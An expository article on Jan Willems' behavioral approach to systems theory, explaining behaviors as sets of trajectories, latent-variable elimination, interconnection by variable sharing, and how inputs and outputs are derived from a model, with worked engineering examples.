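# Willems' behavioral approach: systems as sets of trajectories and control as interconnection

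## What picture of control did Willems question?

The behavioral approach is a mathematical framework for describing systems that change over time and designing controllers for them. Jan C. Willems (1939–2013), a Belgian engineer who was a professor at the University of Groningen for thirty years, developed it from the late 1970s onward. Its basic object is the *trajectory*, a record of how all of a system's variables evolve over time. Willems identified a system with the set of trajectories that its laws allow, and he treated control as joining a second system to the first. Zerz (2008) explains in *Behavioral Systems Theory* that all the variables start on an equal footing, and that the system's laws determine how they can be divided into inputs and outputs, generally in more than one valid way.

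Most control theory makes that division from the start. The field tries to make physical processes do what people want. The University of Groningen's *The legacy of Jan Willems* (2013) lists home thermostats, car suspensions and the positioning of GPS satellites among its uses.

### The parts of a control loop

A heated room with a thermostat has all the parts of the usual picture of control. The room and its radiator are the *plant*, the system that someone wants to control. The thermostat, with its built-in rule, is the *controller*. A *sensor* (the thermometer) gives the controller a measurement, and an *actuator* (a motor on the radiator valve) turns the controller's output into a physical effect. Cold nights and open windows are *disturbances*, outside influences that also act on the room. The controller is supposed to limit the harm they do without restricting the disturbances themselves.

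*Inputs* are the variables that the surroundings impose on a system, and *outputs* are the variables with which the system responds. For the room, the valve position and the weather are inputs and the temperature is an output. For the thermostat, the temperature is the input and the valve position is the output. The room and the thermostat therefore form a *feedback loop*, in which the valve position and the temperature affect each other. A timer that opens the valve at six every morning, whatever the temperature, controls the room without feedback.

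The *state* of a system is the information about its present that, together with future inputs, determines its future. In a simple model of the room, the state is the current temperature, and how the room reached that temperature doesn't matter.

Engineers draw all this as a *signal-flow diagram*, with a box for each component and an arrow for each signal. In *On Interconnections, Control, and Feedback*, Willems (1997) took as the field's standard a diagram in which four arrows meet the plant. Two arrows point in, one for the control input and one for other outside signals, such as disturbances and the desired temperature. Two point out, one for the measurements and one for the variables that the designer cares about. The measurements may not include those variables, since a thermometer in the hall can measure one temperature while the people in the bedroom care about another.

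Willems called this scheme "intelligent control" because its controller is a microprocessor-like supervisor that reacts to sensor measurements. He identified three assumptions that go with it. First, the plant and the controller have distinct roles, and it is always clear which is which. Second, measurements are noisy, so a controller should not differentiate them, because that would amplify the noise. Third, an engineer can connect the controller at any time, and if the sensor signal drops out, the control input goes to a default value until the signal returns. These assumptions fail for a spring-and-damper door closer, the central example in the 1997 paper, though they seem harmless for a thermostat.

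### Differential equations, poles and stability

The room also shows what feedback does to an equation. Measure time in hours and temperature in degrees Celsius. Suppose that it is 10 degrees outside, that the room cools by 0.2 degrees per hour for every degree by which it is warmer than the outdoors, and that the radiator warms it by h degrees per hour. Then the temperature T obeys

dT/dt = −0.2(T − 10) + h.

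A constant h = 2 balances the losses at 20 degrees. The deviation x = T − 20 then satisfies dx/dt = −0.2x, so x(t) = x(0)e^(−0.2t), and a deviation takes about three and a half hours to halve. If a thermostat instead sets h = 2 − 0.8x, the radiator works harder when the room is too cold. (Many household thermostats only switch the heating on and off, but a proportional rule is easier to calculate with.) The equation becomes dx/dt = −x, and a deviation halves in 42 minutes. Feedback also reduces the effect of disturbances. If the outdoor temperature drops to 5 degrees, the room settles at 15 degrees without feedback and at 19 with it.

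Many mechanical and electrical systems need second derivatives too. A weight on a spring with friction obeys, for suitable constants,

x'' + 3x' + 2x = 0,

where x is now the position, x' the velocity and x'' the acceleration. Control theorists treat d/dt as if it were a number and collect the terms: (d²/dt² + 3 d/dt + 2)x = 0, or p(d/dt)x = 0 for short, with p(ξ) = ξ² + 3ξ + 2. This p is the *characteristic polynomial* of the equation. It is useful because of a property of exponentials. Differentiating e^(λt) multiplies it by λ, so inserting x = e^(λt) into the equation gives p(λ)e^(λt) = 0, which holds exactly when p(λ) = 0. Since p(ξ) = (ξ + 1)(ξ + 2), the roots are −1 and −2, and every solution has the form

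x(t) = c₁e^(−t) + c₂e^(−2t).

The starting position and velocity fix the two constants: c₁ = 2x(0) + x'(0) and c₂ = −x(0) − x'(0). A weight that starts from rest at x = 1 follows 2e^(−t) − e^(−2t), which falls to 0.60 after one unit of time and 0.013 after five.

Control theorists call the roots *poles*. *Open Dynamical Systems and their Control* (Willems, 1998) describes them as the exponents of the system's exponential responses. A system is *stable* if all its variables die out once the disturbances are zero, which happens exactly when every pole has a negative real part. Complex poles come in pairs and produce oscillations, and their real part determines whether these fade or grow. A single pole with a positive real part makes the system unstable. For example, the equation x'' − x' − 2x = 0 has poles −1 and 2, and almost all of its solutions grow in magnitude like e^(2t).

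Now suppose someone can apply a force u to the weight, so that x'' + 3x' + 2x = u. A controller that imposes u = −4x − 2x' produces x'' + 5x' + 6x = 0, with poles −2 and −3, and the weight settles faster than before. The rule u = 4x instead produces x'' + 3x' − 2x = 0, which has a pole at about 0.56, so this feedback makes a stable system unstable. *Pole placement* means choosing a controller that puts the poles where the designer wants them.

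### Where the input-output picture came from

If we write y for the weight's position, its equation has the form p(d/dt)y = q(d/dt)u, with q = 1. The fraction G(s) = q(s)/p(s), here 1/(s² + 3s + 2), is the *transfer function*. It describes how a system that starts at rest turns any input signal into an output signal. If p and q have no common factor, G becomes infinite exactly at the poles, which is how they got their name. Transfer functions also make large designs manageable, because when the output of one device feeds the input of the next, the engineer just multiplies the two functions.

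Willems (2002), in *The Behavioral Approach to Systems and Control*, credited the idea to Lord Rayleigh and Oliver Heaviside in the early twentieth century. Circuit theorists used it routinely from the 1920s, and control engineers, including Harry Nyquist and Hendrik Bode, took it up in the 1930s. Engineers at the time were concerned with telephony. According to Trentelman (2015), in *Een diepe denker*, an obituary of his former teacher, Bell Laboratories needed amplifiers for long-distance lines, but the available ones distorted the signal because their gain varied with its strength. Harold Stephen Black addressed this by feeding the output back into the amplifier.

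If an amplifier has gain A and a circuit subtracts a fraction β of the output y from the input u, then y = A(u − βy), which gives y = A/(1 + Aβ) · u. With β = 0.1, a gain of 10,000 yields an overall amplification of 9.99, and a gain of 5,000 yields 9.98, so the raw gain can halve without the caller noticing. A weak signal enters the amplifier at one end and a strong one leaves at the other, so the arrows in the diagram describe it well. Trentelman claims that this way of thinking, natural for amplifiers, came to dominate the whole field once its results proved useful elsewhere.

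Around 1950 the mathematician Norbert Wiener promoted the idea of the *black box*, a system studied only through the relation between its inputs and outputs, and tried to extend it to nonlinear systems. Control was then becoming a discipline of its own. Its international federation formed in 1956 and held its first world congress in Moscow in 1960 (Åström and Kumar, *Control*, 2014).

At about that time Rudolf Kalman's work brought the state into the models. The standard equations became

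dx/dt = Ax + Bu, y = Cx + Du,

where x is a list of state variables, u and y are the inputs and outputs, and A, B, C and D are matrices of constants. For the weight, the state consists of position x₁ and velocity x₂, and the equations read x₁' = x₂ and x₂' = −2x₁ − 3x₂ + u, with y = x₁. What this adds is easiest to see when u = 0. A map from inputs to outputs assigns one single output to the input zero. Yet with no force on it the weight has a whole family of possible motions, one for each starting position and velocity. Willems (2006), in *Open Dynamical Systems and Their Origins*, drew the conclusion that a physical system is seldom an input-output map. He thought far better of Kalman's models, which take care of initial conditions and allow for nonlinearity and for laws that change over time. But they still sort the variables into causes and effects before the analysis begins.

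Mathematicians had meanwhile taken a different approach. Their main example was a planet, whose whole orbit can be determined from its present position and velocity using Newton's equations with the sun's gravity included. In the tradition of Henri Poincaré, George Birkhoff and Stephen Smale, a dynamical system is a set of states with a rule φ(t, x) that gives the state reached after time t from the state x. Such a system is *closed*, meaning that nothing outside it influences it, so anyone modeling a room must also model the weather or assume it is fixed. Willems (2008), in *Foundations of (Linear) System Theory*, acknowledged that chaos theory and cellular automata fit this framework, but asked how its founders could forget Newton's second law, which relates a body's motion to a force without specifying where the force comes from. Control needs *open* systems, which interact with their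 environment. Engineers had kept the environment in their models, but only as inputs.

### Willems and his objection

Willems began his career working within the input-output picture he later questioned. He was born in Bruges, studied engineering in Ghent, moved to the United States in 1963 and received his doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1968. His thesis on input-output stability became the textbook *The Analysis of Feedback Systems* (1971). After some years as an assistant professor at MIT, he moved to Groningen in 1973 to build up the subject there. He retired in 2003, became a guest professor at the University of Leuven, and published nearly a hundred more works.

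Trentelman places the first statement of the behavioral ideas in a 1979 paper in the now-defunct journal *Ricerche di Automatica*. A fuller treatment, "From time series to linear system", appeared in *Automatica* (1986–87) in three parts, on linear systems, exact modeling and approximate modeling. In *Publications*, the list on his Leuven web page, Willems dates "Paradigms and puzzles in the theory of dynamical systems" to 1991 and the paper on interconnections and feedback to 1997. In their textbook, *Introduction to Mathematical Systems Theory*, Polderman and Willems (1998) worked out the approach for linear systems with constant coefficients. The book is still in use, and large parts of DISC's *Behavioral Systems Theory* (2026), a Dutch graduate course, follow it closely. The survey "The behavioral approach to open and interconnected systems" appeared in *IEEE Control Systems Magazine*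 in 2007. In *The Behavioral Approach to Systems Theory*, Lorch and Tan (2018) describe it as a common inspiration for later work that applies category theory, the abstract mathematics of composition, to systems.

Willems admitted in 1997 that control theorists were slower than modelers to accept his view. He saw two reasons: it is natural to regard control actions as inputs and measurements as outputs, and starting from such a division seems to lose no generality, because every linear system with constant coefficients provably admits some division into inputs and outputs. *Interconnected Systems* (Willems, 2008) quotes the prominent Swedish control theorist Karl Johan Åström, who in 2006 called block diagrams "unsuitable for serious physical modeling". Åström's remark supports Willems on modeling but leaves open whether control needs to distinguish inputs from outputs.

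In *Remarks on Modeling Interconnected Systems* (2009), Willems argued that physical laws restrict which values can occur together but do not make one variable the cause and another the effect. "A physical system is not a signal processor," he wrote three times in the four-page note. Ohm's law, V = RI, holds for a resistor whether a battery fixes the voltage or some other source fixes the current, so the law does not determine which of the two is the input. An earlier Willems paper, *The Behavioral Approach to Modeling and Control of Dynamical Systems*, gives the example of a metal bar. An external heater may drive the bar's temperature, but a hot bar also radiates, and then the temperature more nearly drives the flow of heat, under the same equation. Willems objected to assigning inputs and outputs before writing down the laws. An engineer may well find afterward that certain variables can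 serve as inputs, and Willems thought that logic devices often require an input-output structure.

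## What is a system, if it is not a map from inputs to outputs?

Willems held that a mathematical model describes a system by ruling out what cannot happen. Ohm's law, for example, allows a 2-ohm resistor to carry 3 amps at 6 volts but not at 10 volts. Polderman and Willems call a model "an exclusion law" in the opening of their textbook, which Lynch (2023) reprints in *Introduction to Introduction to Mathematical Systems Theory*. Kepler's laws exclude planetary orbits that are not ellipses, and an economist's production function excludes output that the available labor and raw materials could not produce.

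### Universum and behavior

Before writing down any law, a modeler can collect all conceivable outcomes of a phenomenon into a set, which Willems called the *universum*. The outcomes that the law allows form a subset called the *behavior*. For a resistor, the universum is the plane of all voltage-current pairs (V, I), and the behavior is the line V = RI. For an ideal gas, an outcome is a quadruple (P, V, N, θ) of pressure, volume, amount of gas and temperature. The behavior is the set of quadruples with PV = kNθ, where k is a physical constant.

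When a system changes over time, each outcome is a whole trajectory, so Willems defined a dynamical system as a triple (T, W, B). T is the set of times, W is the set of values the variables can take at a single time, and B, the behavior, is a subset of the universum W^T, the set of all functions from T to W.

Newton's second law for a body of mass m defines a system whose time axis is the real numbers, so T = ℝ. At each moment the body has a position x and a force F acting on it, with three coordinates each, so W = ℝ³ × ℝ³. The behavior contains all pairs of functions (x, F) with F = mx''. If m = 2 and the body moves along a line, the path x(t) = t² together with the constant force F = 4 is in the behavior, but the same path with F = 0 is not. When F = 0, the behavior contains the motions x(t) = a + bt for every a and b. The definition does not need to mention a state.

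T can include space as well as time. For a heated metal bar, each element of T is a position on the bar and a time, and a trajectory gives the temperature and heat supply at every position and time. Maxwell's equations also fit this framework. They are eight equations for ten quantities (the components of the electric field, the magnetic field and the current density, plus the charge density), and Willems thought it inappropriate to force the equations into input-output form.

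Most theorems in this approach are about behaviors with two further properties, which Zerz defines without referring to equations. A behavior is *linear* if sums and multiples of allowed trajectories are also allowed. It is *time-invariant* if an allowed trajectory is still allowed when shifted earlier or later in time. Newton's second law has both properties.

### One behavior, many descriptions

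A behavior does not have to come from a differential equation. In *Modelling dynamical systems using manifest and latent variables*, Willems (2000) used Kepler's laws as an example. Under these laws, each planet's orbit is an ellipse with the sun at one focus, the line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and the square of the period is proportional to the cube of the ellipse's major axis.

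Newton derived an equation for the same motion. In *Modeling Interconnected Systems*, Willems (2008) obtained it by combining three laws. The second law relates a force to the planet's acceleration, F₁ = mx''. The law of gravity gives, in suitable units, F₂ = me/|x|², where e is the unit vector from the sun toward the planet. The third law requires F₁ + F₂ = 0. Eliminating the forces and canceling the mass leaves x'' + e/|x|² = 0. Willems presented this as another representation of Kepler's laws. Taken literally, the two sets of trajectories differ, because Newton's equation also allows a comet that passes the sun once and never returns. Comparing behaviors shows whether two descriptions are equivalent, even when one is geometric and the other uses calculus.

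Two equations describe the same system if they have the same solutions, as V = RI and I = V/R do. Differentiating V = RI gives V' = RI', which describes a larger behavior because it also allows V = RI + c for any constant c. Adam and Dahleh (2019), in *On the Abstract Structure of the Behavioral Approach to Systems Theory*, compare equations to syntax and the behavior to semantics. On this view, a property belongs to the system only if it depends on the behavior alone.

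For linear systems with constant coefficients, there is a standard form. The equations read

R₀w + R₁w' + … + Rₙw⁽ⁿ⁾ = 0,

where w is the list of all variables and the Rᵢ are matrices of constants. Willems abbreviated this to R(d/dt)w = 0, where R(ξ) = R₀ + R₁ξ + … + Rₙξⁿ is a matrix whose entries are polynomials. He called it a *kernel representation*, because mathematicians call the set of functions that an operator sends to zero its kernel. The weight on a spring from the previous section, with x'' + 3x' + 2x = u, has w = (x, u) and

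R(ξ) = [ξ² + 3ξ + 2, −1].

The matrix has one row for the equation and one column for each of the two variables. Open systems usually have fewer equations than variables, because the laws leave some variables free for the environment to set.

Not every linear, time-invariant behavior has a kernel representation. Consider the set of all sequences of numbers, one for each second, that have only finitely many nonzero values. This behavior is linear and time-invariant because it contains all sums, multiples and shifts of its members. But any finite stretch of numbers occurs in one of these sequences, and a difference equation relates only a few neighboring values at a time, so an equation that holds for all of them holds for every other sequence too. According to Zerz, the missing property in discrete time is *completeness*, which means roughly that a trajectory belongs to the behavior if all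 its finite pieces do. In 2008 she reported that the corresponding question for continuous time was still partly open.

### Latent variables and how to eliminate them

Models usually contain more variables than their users care about. An engineer who wants the relation between voltage and current at a socket also has to describe currents inside the device. Willems called the variables that a model aims to describe *manifest* and the auxiliary ones *latent*. The *full behavior* contains the joint trajectories (w, ℓ) of manifest variables w and latent variables ℓ. The *manifest behavior* contains every w for which some ℓ exists such that (w, ℓ) is in the full behavior. Willems's examples of latent variables include state variables, momenta in mechanics, prices in economics and the wave function in quantum mechanics.

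The definition raises a practical question: if differential equations describe the full behavior, do differential equations in w alone describe the manifest one? A small circuit shows what the question involves. Two branches run side by side between the same two wires. One consists of a 1-ohm resistor and a 1-farad capacitor in series, and the other of a 1-henry inductor and another 1-ohm resistor in series. The manifest variables are the voltage V between the wires and the total current I. The latent variables are the branch currents I₁ and I₂ and the capacitor's voltage v. The laws of the components give

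V = I₁ + v, v' = I₁, V = I₂' + I₂, I = I₁ + I₂.

Differentiating the first equation and inserting the second gives V' = I₁' + I₁. Adding the third gives

V' + V = I' + I.

So every allowed pair (V, I) obeys this equation. Conversely, every pair that obeys it has latent trajectories. To construct them, we take any solution I₂ of I₂' + I₂ = V and set I₁ = I − I₂ and v = V − I₁. Then I₁' + I₁ = I' + I − V = V', so v' = V' − I₁' = I₁, and all four laws hold. The manifest behavior therefore has the kernel representation R(ξ) = [ξ + 1, −(ξ + 1)].

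The converse is easy to forget, and a careless elimination can let in trajectories that the circuit does not have. Suppose an engineer treats d/dt as a number and puts both branches over a common denominator. The result is I'' + 2I' + I = V'' + 2V' + V. Every trajectory of the circuit satisfies this equation, but so does V = 0 with I = te^(−t), which the circuit does not allow. When V = 0, each branch current is a multiple of e^(−t), so their sum is too. Willems worked out the same circuit with general components and found that the second-order equation is correct when the branches have different time constants, while a first-order equation replaces it when the time constants are equal, as they are here.

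The *elimination theorem* guarantees that latent variables can always be eliminated from linear differential equations with constant coefficients. Suppose the full behavior has the laws R(d/dt)w = M(d/dt)ℓ, where R and M are polynomial matrices with equally many rows. Then we can always find equations in w alone, R'(d/dt)w = 0 with R' again a polynomial matrix, whose solutions are exactly the trajectories in the manifest behavior. The proof combines the equations in reversible steps, much like eliminating unknowns in school algebra, until the latent variables appear in as few equations as possible. The equations that still contain ℓ then have a solution ℓ for every w, so they don't restrict w, and the equations without ℓ form R'(d/dt)w = 0.

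The theorem also limits the number of equations to the number of manifest variables, although the order of the derivatives may rise. It extends to linear partial differential equations with constant coefficients, but not to nonlinear equations in general. For example, the law w = ℓ², for real w and ℓ, has the manifest behavior w ≥ 0, which is an inequality. In 2002 Willems described the extension to nonlinear and time-varying systems as ongoing research.

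### Joining two systems

Joining two systems means that the laws of both must hold. If they share all their variables, the behavior of the *interconnection* is the intersection B₁ ∩ B₂. For example, when a 12-volt battery with an internal resistance of 1 ohm is connected to a 2-ohm resistor, the battery allows any voltage V and current I with V = 12 − I, and the resistor allows any with V = 2I. Both equations hold only at 8 volts and 4 amps, and neither device determines these values first and passes them to the other.

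Usually two systems share only some of their variables. Suppose one law relates v to u and another relates u to z. Adam and Dahleh describe the textbook way to combine them, which is to extend both behaviors to triples (v, u, z), with z unrestricted in the first and v unrestricted in the second, and then take the intersection. The shared variable u must then satisfy both laws, so a restriction on z can restrict v through u.

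Physical devices meet at *terminals*, such as wires, pipe ends or the pins of a machine part, and each terminal usually carries two variables at once. The kind of terminal determines how they match, as Willems set out:

| Kind of terminal | These become equal | These add up to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical | Potentials | Currents |
| Mechanical, along a line | Positions | Forces |
| Thermal | Temperatures | Heat flows |
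| Hydraulic | Pressures | Mass flows |

The zero sums come from a sign convention. Each device counts a flow as positive when it enters that device, so a flow from one device to the other is negative for the first and positive for the second. Apart from the sign, the two terminals have the same variables after the connection, which Willems called *variable sharing*. Only differences between potentials or positions are measurable, but the model has to include the potentials and positions themselves because a connection sets them equal.

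*Ports and Terminals* (Willems, 2010) gives the behavior of two circuits joined by one wire. A trajectory of the remaining terminals is allowed if there are a potential V and a current I such that the first circuit allows it with (V, I) on the joined wire and the second allows it with (V, −I). V and I are now latent variables.

### Two tanks and a pipe

Willems turned these definitions into a procedure for building models, which he called *tearing, zooming and linking*. Tearing means dividing the system into subsystems, zooming means modeling each one separately, and linking means adding the equations for the connections. His standard example is two open water tanks joined by a pipe, where water can also enter or leave at the far left and far right.

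Tearing gives three subsystems: the left tank (1), the pipe (2) and the right tank (3). Each has an opening on its left, with pressure p and inflow f, and one on its right, with pressure q and inflow g. Let h₁ be the water level in the left tank, A₁ the area of its base, p₀ the air pressure and ρh₁ the extra pressure that the water produces at the bottom. Zooming in on this tank gives

A₁h₁' = f₁ + g₁,
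p₁ − p₀ − ρh₁ = b₁f₁|f₁|,
q₁ − p₀ − ρh₁ = c₁g₁|g₁|.

The first line states that the level rises as water comes in. The other two express Bernoulli's law, which makes the flow through an opening proportional to the square root of the pressure difference across it. Here b₁ and c₁ are constants that depend on the openings. The right tank has the same equations with the index 3. For the pipe, what enters at one end leaves at the other, and the pressure falls in proportion to the flow:

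f₂ + g₂ = 0, p₂ − q₂ = αf₂.

Linking adds the hydraulic connection laws at both ends of the pipe:

q₁ = p₂, g₁ + f₂ = 0, q₂ = p₃, g₂ + f₃ = 0.

The manifest variables are the pressures and flows at the outer openings (p₁, f₁, q₃ and g₃), and the rest are latent. The model has twelve equations in fourteen variables, and building it did not require deciding which variables are inputs.

Some of the elimination is easy to do by hand. Write u for the flow through the pipe from left to right, so that f₂ = f₃ = u and g₁ = g₂ = −u. The pressures at the ends of the pipe then cancel, and what remains of the inner equations is

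A₁h₁' = f₁ − u, A₃h₃' = u + g₃, ρ(h₁ − h₃) = αu + (c₁ + b₃)u|u|.

The difference between the levels determines the flow. Capping the outer openings is a further interconnection, because a cap is itself a system with the law "no flow". It adds the equations f₁ = 0 and g₃ = 0. If A₁, A₃, ρ and α all equal 1 and the losses at the inner openings are negligible, the difference d = h₁ − h₃ obeys d' = −2d. Levels that start at 3 and 1 both approach 2, and their difference shrinks as 2e^(−2t).

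The same procedure works for larger systems. Willems represented the layout of a system as a graph in which each vertex is a subsystem and each edge is a pair of joined terminals. Unconnected terminals, which he called leaves, allow the whole system to interact with its environment. The finished model can serve as one vertex in a bigger graph. A computer can assemble the equations from a database of laws for standard components and connections. This produces many trivial equations. For the two-branch circuit above, Willems listed four components and two connecting pieces, with 28 latent variables and 24 equations (counting a chain of equal potentials as one equation). The elimination theorem makes such a model usable because it guarantees that the whole list reduces to equations in V and I, in this case a single one.

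### Inputs meet inputs

The two tanks can also be bolted directly together, without the pipe. For each tank considered alone, pressures are the natural inputs and flows the natural outputs, because the surroundings set the pressure at an opening and the tank responds with a flow that depends on this pressure and on the water level. The connection laws are now q₁ = p₃ and g₁ + f₃ = 0. The first equates two inputs, and the second equates two outputs up to sign. A signal-flow diagram allows neither, because each of its arrows has to run from the output of one box to the input of another.

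An engineer can fix the diagram by swapping the input and output of the right tank. The tank then takes the flow f₃ as input and gives the pressure p₃ = p₀ + ρh₃ + b₃f₃|f₃| as output, so arrows can connect the boxes. But two identical tanks need different boxes, and which box a tank needs depends on its neighbor, so an engineer can't draw one box in advance and reuse it everywhere. The diagram also contains a loop without delay. The flow out of the left tank depends on the pressure at the same instant, and that pressure depends on the flow, so a simulator has to solve an equation at every step.

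Two masses make the difficulty worse. Let an outside force E push a body of mass M₁, and let F₁ and F₂ be the forces that this body and a second one, of mass M₂, feel at the point where someone will weld them together:

M₁x₁'' = E + F₁, M₂x₂'' = F₂.

Here the forces are the natural inputs and the positions are the natural outputs. Welding the bodies together imposes x₁ = x₂ and F₁ + F₂ = 0, which again pairs outputs with outputs and inputs with inputs. Adding the equations of motion gives (M₁ + M₂)x'' = E, the equation for a single body of mass M₁ + M₂. With M₁ = 1, M₂ = 3 and E = 8, the joined body accelerates at 2, and the weld transmits a force of 6.

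To draw the welded masses with arrows, one has to reverse the second mass's input and output and compute its force from its position, which means differentiating twice. Each separate mass also has two state variables, position and velocity, but the welded body has only two in total. Åström (2012), in *Origins of Equation-Based Modeling*, gives this loss of states as a reason why block diagrams do not compose. Willems wrote that signal-flow graphs cannot treat the joining of two identical masses *symmetrically*, though this is a routine operation for welders and bricklayers. He didn't deny that some diagram exists. His argument relies only on the diagram being asymmetric when the physics is symmetric.

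### Where terminals run out

Variable sharing through terminals assumes that each subsystem has a finite list of terminals, and that a modeler can write the list before knowing what the subsystem will interact with. According to Lorch and Tan, Willems conceded in his 2007 survey that this assumption fails for three kinds of interaction.

Gravitation among many bodies is hard to model as systems connected through terminals listed in advance. Every pair of bodies interacts, so a group of three has three interactions, but two such groups together have fifteen. Nine of these are between bodies in different groups, and a model of either group alone could not have included terminals for them. In a comment on Lorch and Tan's article, Steve Huntsman proposed a partial remedy. Some numerical methods approximate the pull of a distant group without computing every pair, which reduces the number of interactions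 to roughly the number of bodies.

When two plates touch along a surface, heat can pass between them at every point of contact, so a finite list of temperatures and heat flows is not enough to describe the connection. Willems considered an extension to surface contact mandatory for process engineering. Finally, the graph of an interconnected system stays fixed, but when objects collide, bounce, roll or slide, connections appear and vanish depending on where the objects are.

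These concessions limit the procedure more than the definition of a system. The possible joint motions of the planets form a behavior in Willems's sense, as do those of two billiard balls. A modeler can still describe each behavior by requiring several laws to hold at once, but cannot divide either system into modules that can be described once and reused anywhere.

Lorch and Tan add an objection of their own to the definition itself. Willems required every combination of a manifest and a latent value to be at least conceivable. A particle on a sphere, with its position manifest and its velocity latent, does not meet this requirement, because its velocity must be tangent to the sphere, so the possible velocities depend on its position. It seems easy to answer this objection by taking all positions and velocities in ordinary space as the universum and making "the particle stays on the sphere"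 one of the laws. This is less elegant, but it preserves the definition. One-way devices such as amplifiers raise a harder problem, which a later section discusses.

### Bond graphs and Modelica

Others shared Willems's dissatisfaction with arrows. Henry Paynter of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced *bond graphs* in 1961. A bond between two components carries an effort and a flow, such as a voltage and a current or a force and a velocity, whose product is the power that passes between them. Joined components have equal efforts, and their flows add to zero. A 2007 series on modeling in IEEE Control Systems Magazine included an article on bond graphs by Peter Gawthrop and Geraint Bevan, followed by Willems's survey as a complement.

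Willems thought bond graphs were much more useful for physical modeling than signal-flow diagrams, but he did not accept power as the basis for connections. Welding two parts together equates their positions. Equal velocities are not enough, since two cars can drive at the same speed a mile apart. The product of a position and a force is not a power, so a scheme based on power does not cover this connection.

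His other objection concerned electricity. The zero point for potentials is arbitrary, so adding the same constant to all of them must not change any physical quantity. If a circuit has n wires with potentials V₁ to Vₙ and currents I₁ to Iₙ, the expression V₁I₁ + … + VₙIₙ for the power entering through them stays the same only if the currents always add up to zero. Willems called a set of wires with this property a *port*. A single wire is normally not a port, so the energy flowing through it is not well defined, even though the wire can be connected to another. He concluded that systems connect through terminals and exchange energy through ports, and that a theory of interconnection should begin with terminals.

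Software developers reached a similar position through practice. Hilding Elmqvist wrote a simulator based on block diagrams in Lund in 1972. In his 1978 doctoral thesis, he proposed a language in which users write down balance equations and leave the rest to the computer. Åström calls the ideas great but premature. They returned in the 1990s in *Modelica*, a language for physical modeling whose first specification appeared in September 1997 and which had seven compilers by 2012. A Modelica user describes components by equations and connects them. The compiler removes redundant variables, sorts the remaining equations into small blocks that it can solve one after another, and generates code for the simulation. The order of computation is set only at this stage, to make the equations easier for the computer to solve.

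Elmqvist's thesis is a year older than Willems's first statement of the behavioral ideas. In his history, Åström lists behavioral systems as one of several views of modeling, but doesn't credit them as the source of Modelica. The resemblance is therefore independent support for Willems's account of modeling. The history gives less support to his view of control, since Åström also describes block diagrams as "essential for control".

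### Joining as composition of relations

Category theorists recognized a familiar form of composition in Willems's definition. Functions compose in sequence, by computing b = f(a) from a and then c = g(b) from b. Relations compose without any computing. If R is a set of pairs (a, b) and S is a set of pairs (b, c), their composite consists of the pairs (a, c) for which some b exists with (a, b) in R and (b, c) in S. Lorch and Tan point out that this is variable sharing, with b as the shared variable, and that it gives priority to neither system and neither direction.

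A resistor R₁ in a wire, for instance, relates the potential and current (V, I) at its left end to (V*, I*) at its right end by V − V* = R₁I and I = I*, with both currents counted from left to right. Composing this with a second resistor R₂ and hiding the values where they meet gives V − V* = (R₁ + R₂)I, the rule for resistors in series. One can read the result in either direction.

Fong, Sobociński and Rapisarda developed this for a class of systems in *Categorical approach to open and interconnected dynamical systems* (2016). As Lorch and Tan describe it, the paper translates diagrams, built from a few basic pieces under fixed rules, into discrete-time linear time-invariant systems. Every system of this class has a diagram, and two diagrams describe the same system only if the rules turn one into the other. Engineers can therefore keep using their diagrams, as long as they read them as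 relations.

Adam and Dahleh explain what it means to join two systems with different universa. They treat a system as a map that places each allowed outcome among the conceivable ones, and then define maps between systems. Sharing variables then amounts to gluing two systems along a common subsystem. Category theorists call this construction a *pushout*, and topologists use it to glue two spaces along a common part. Adam and Dahleh also prove that solving two lists of equations together gives the same result as solving them separately and joining the behaviors.

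They ultimately want to understand effects that arise only when systems interact, such as cascading failures in infrastructure, and they trace these effects to lost information. Two equations are enough to produce such a loss. Suppose one system obeys w + ℓ = 0 and another obeys w − ℓ = 0, where w is manifest and ℓ is latent. Each system alone allows every value of w. If a modeler eliminates ℓ from both and then joins them through w, every value still seems possible. But if the two systems also share ℓ, only w = 0 remains. A modeler can therefore safely eliminate a latent variable only when no other system will connect to it.

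## What becomes of inputs, outputs and controllability?

Engineers who adopt Willems's definition of a system still need to know which variables they can set and how much a system's past limits what it can do next. Willems (1983) wanted to derive the inputs and outputs from the mathematical model, so he had to define them as properties of a behavior.

### Free variables

A variable is *free* if, for every function of time (usually restricted to smooth functions), the system's laws allow a trajectory in which the variable equals that function. In Newton's second law, F = mx'', the force is free because every force produces some motion. The position is also free, because for every smooth motion there is a force that produces it. But the two are not free together, since the motion determines the force.

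A set of variables is *maximally free* if its members are free together and adding any other variable would end this freedom. The European Embedded Control Institute's *Kernel Representations* (2010), a lecture from a graduate course on the behavioral approach, defines inputs as the members of a maximally free set and outputs as the remaining variables. The inputs need not determine the outputs completely. For the weight on a spring, a given force u determines the position only up to a term c₁e^(−t) + c₂e^(−2t), which depends on how the weight started.

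As the first section explained, either the voltage or the current can be the input for a 2-ohm resistor, with V = 2I. Willems (2002) welcomed this freedom of choice in *Inputs and Outputs*, writing "THIS IS A GOOD THING!" on a slide. Either way, the resistor has one input and one output.

Every behavior with a kernel representation R(d/dt)w = 0 likewise has a fixed number of inputs, though there is often more than one way to choose which variables they are. Once redundant equations are removed, the rows of R are independent. Calculating the outputs from the inputs requires as many outputs as equations, so the columns of R that belong to the outputs must form a square matrix, which must also have a nonzero determinant. The number of outputs therefore equals the number of rows, and the remaining variables are inputs. A matrix with independent rows always contains at least one such square block,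 and often several, each giving a different choice of outputs.

Not every set of the right number of variables can serve as inputs. The resistor in a wire from the previous section has potentials V and V* and currents I and I* at its two ends, with V − V* = R₁I and I = I*. Four variables and two equations leave two inputs. Any of the six possible pairs can serve as inputs except the two currents, which cannot be set independently because I = I*.

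In the equation w₁' = w₂, choosing w₁ as input makes the system a differentiator, and choosing w₂ makes it an integrator. Both choices satisfy the definition, but a differentiator can turn a curve with a corner into an output that jumps. Engineers therefore prefer a *proper* transfer function, in which the degree of the numerator does not exceed that of the denominator, because the output is then at least as smooth as the input. The integrator's 1/s is proper and the differentiator's s is not. Every linear behavior with constant coefficients has at least one proper partition, which can be found by choosing the output columns whose determinant has the highest degree.

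Both partitions are proper for the resistor, so we can't use this criterion to choose between them. Willems granted that an input should in some way cause the output, but he followed the custom in control theory and required only that the input be free.

### Counting outputs and states

Two numbers summarize much of a linear behavior B. The first, p(B), is the number of outputs, which equals the number of independent equations. The second, n(B), is the smallest number of state variables with which a state model can describe B. Neither depends on which equations we use to represent B.

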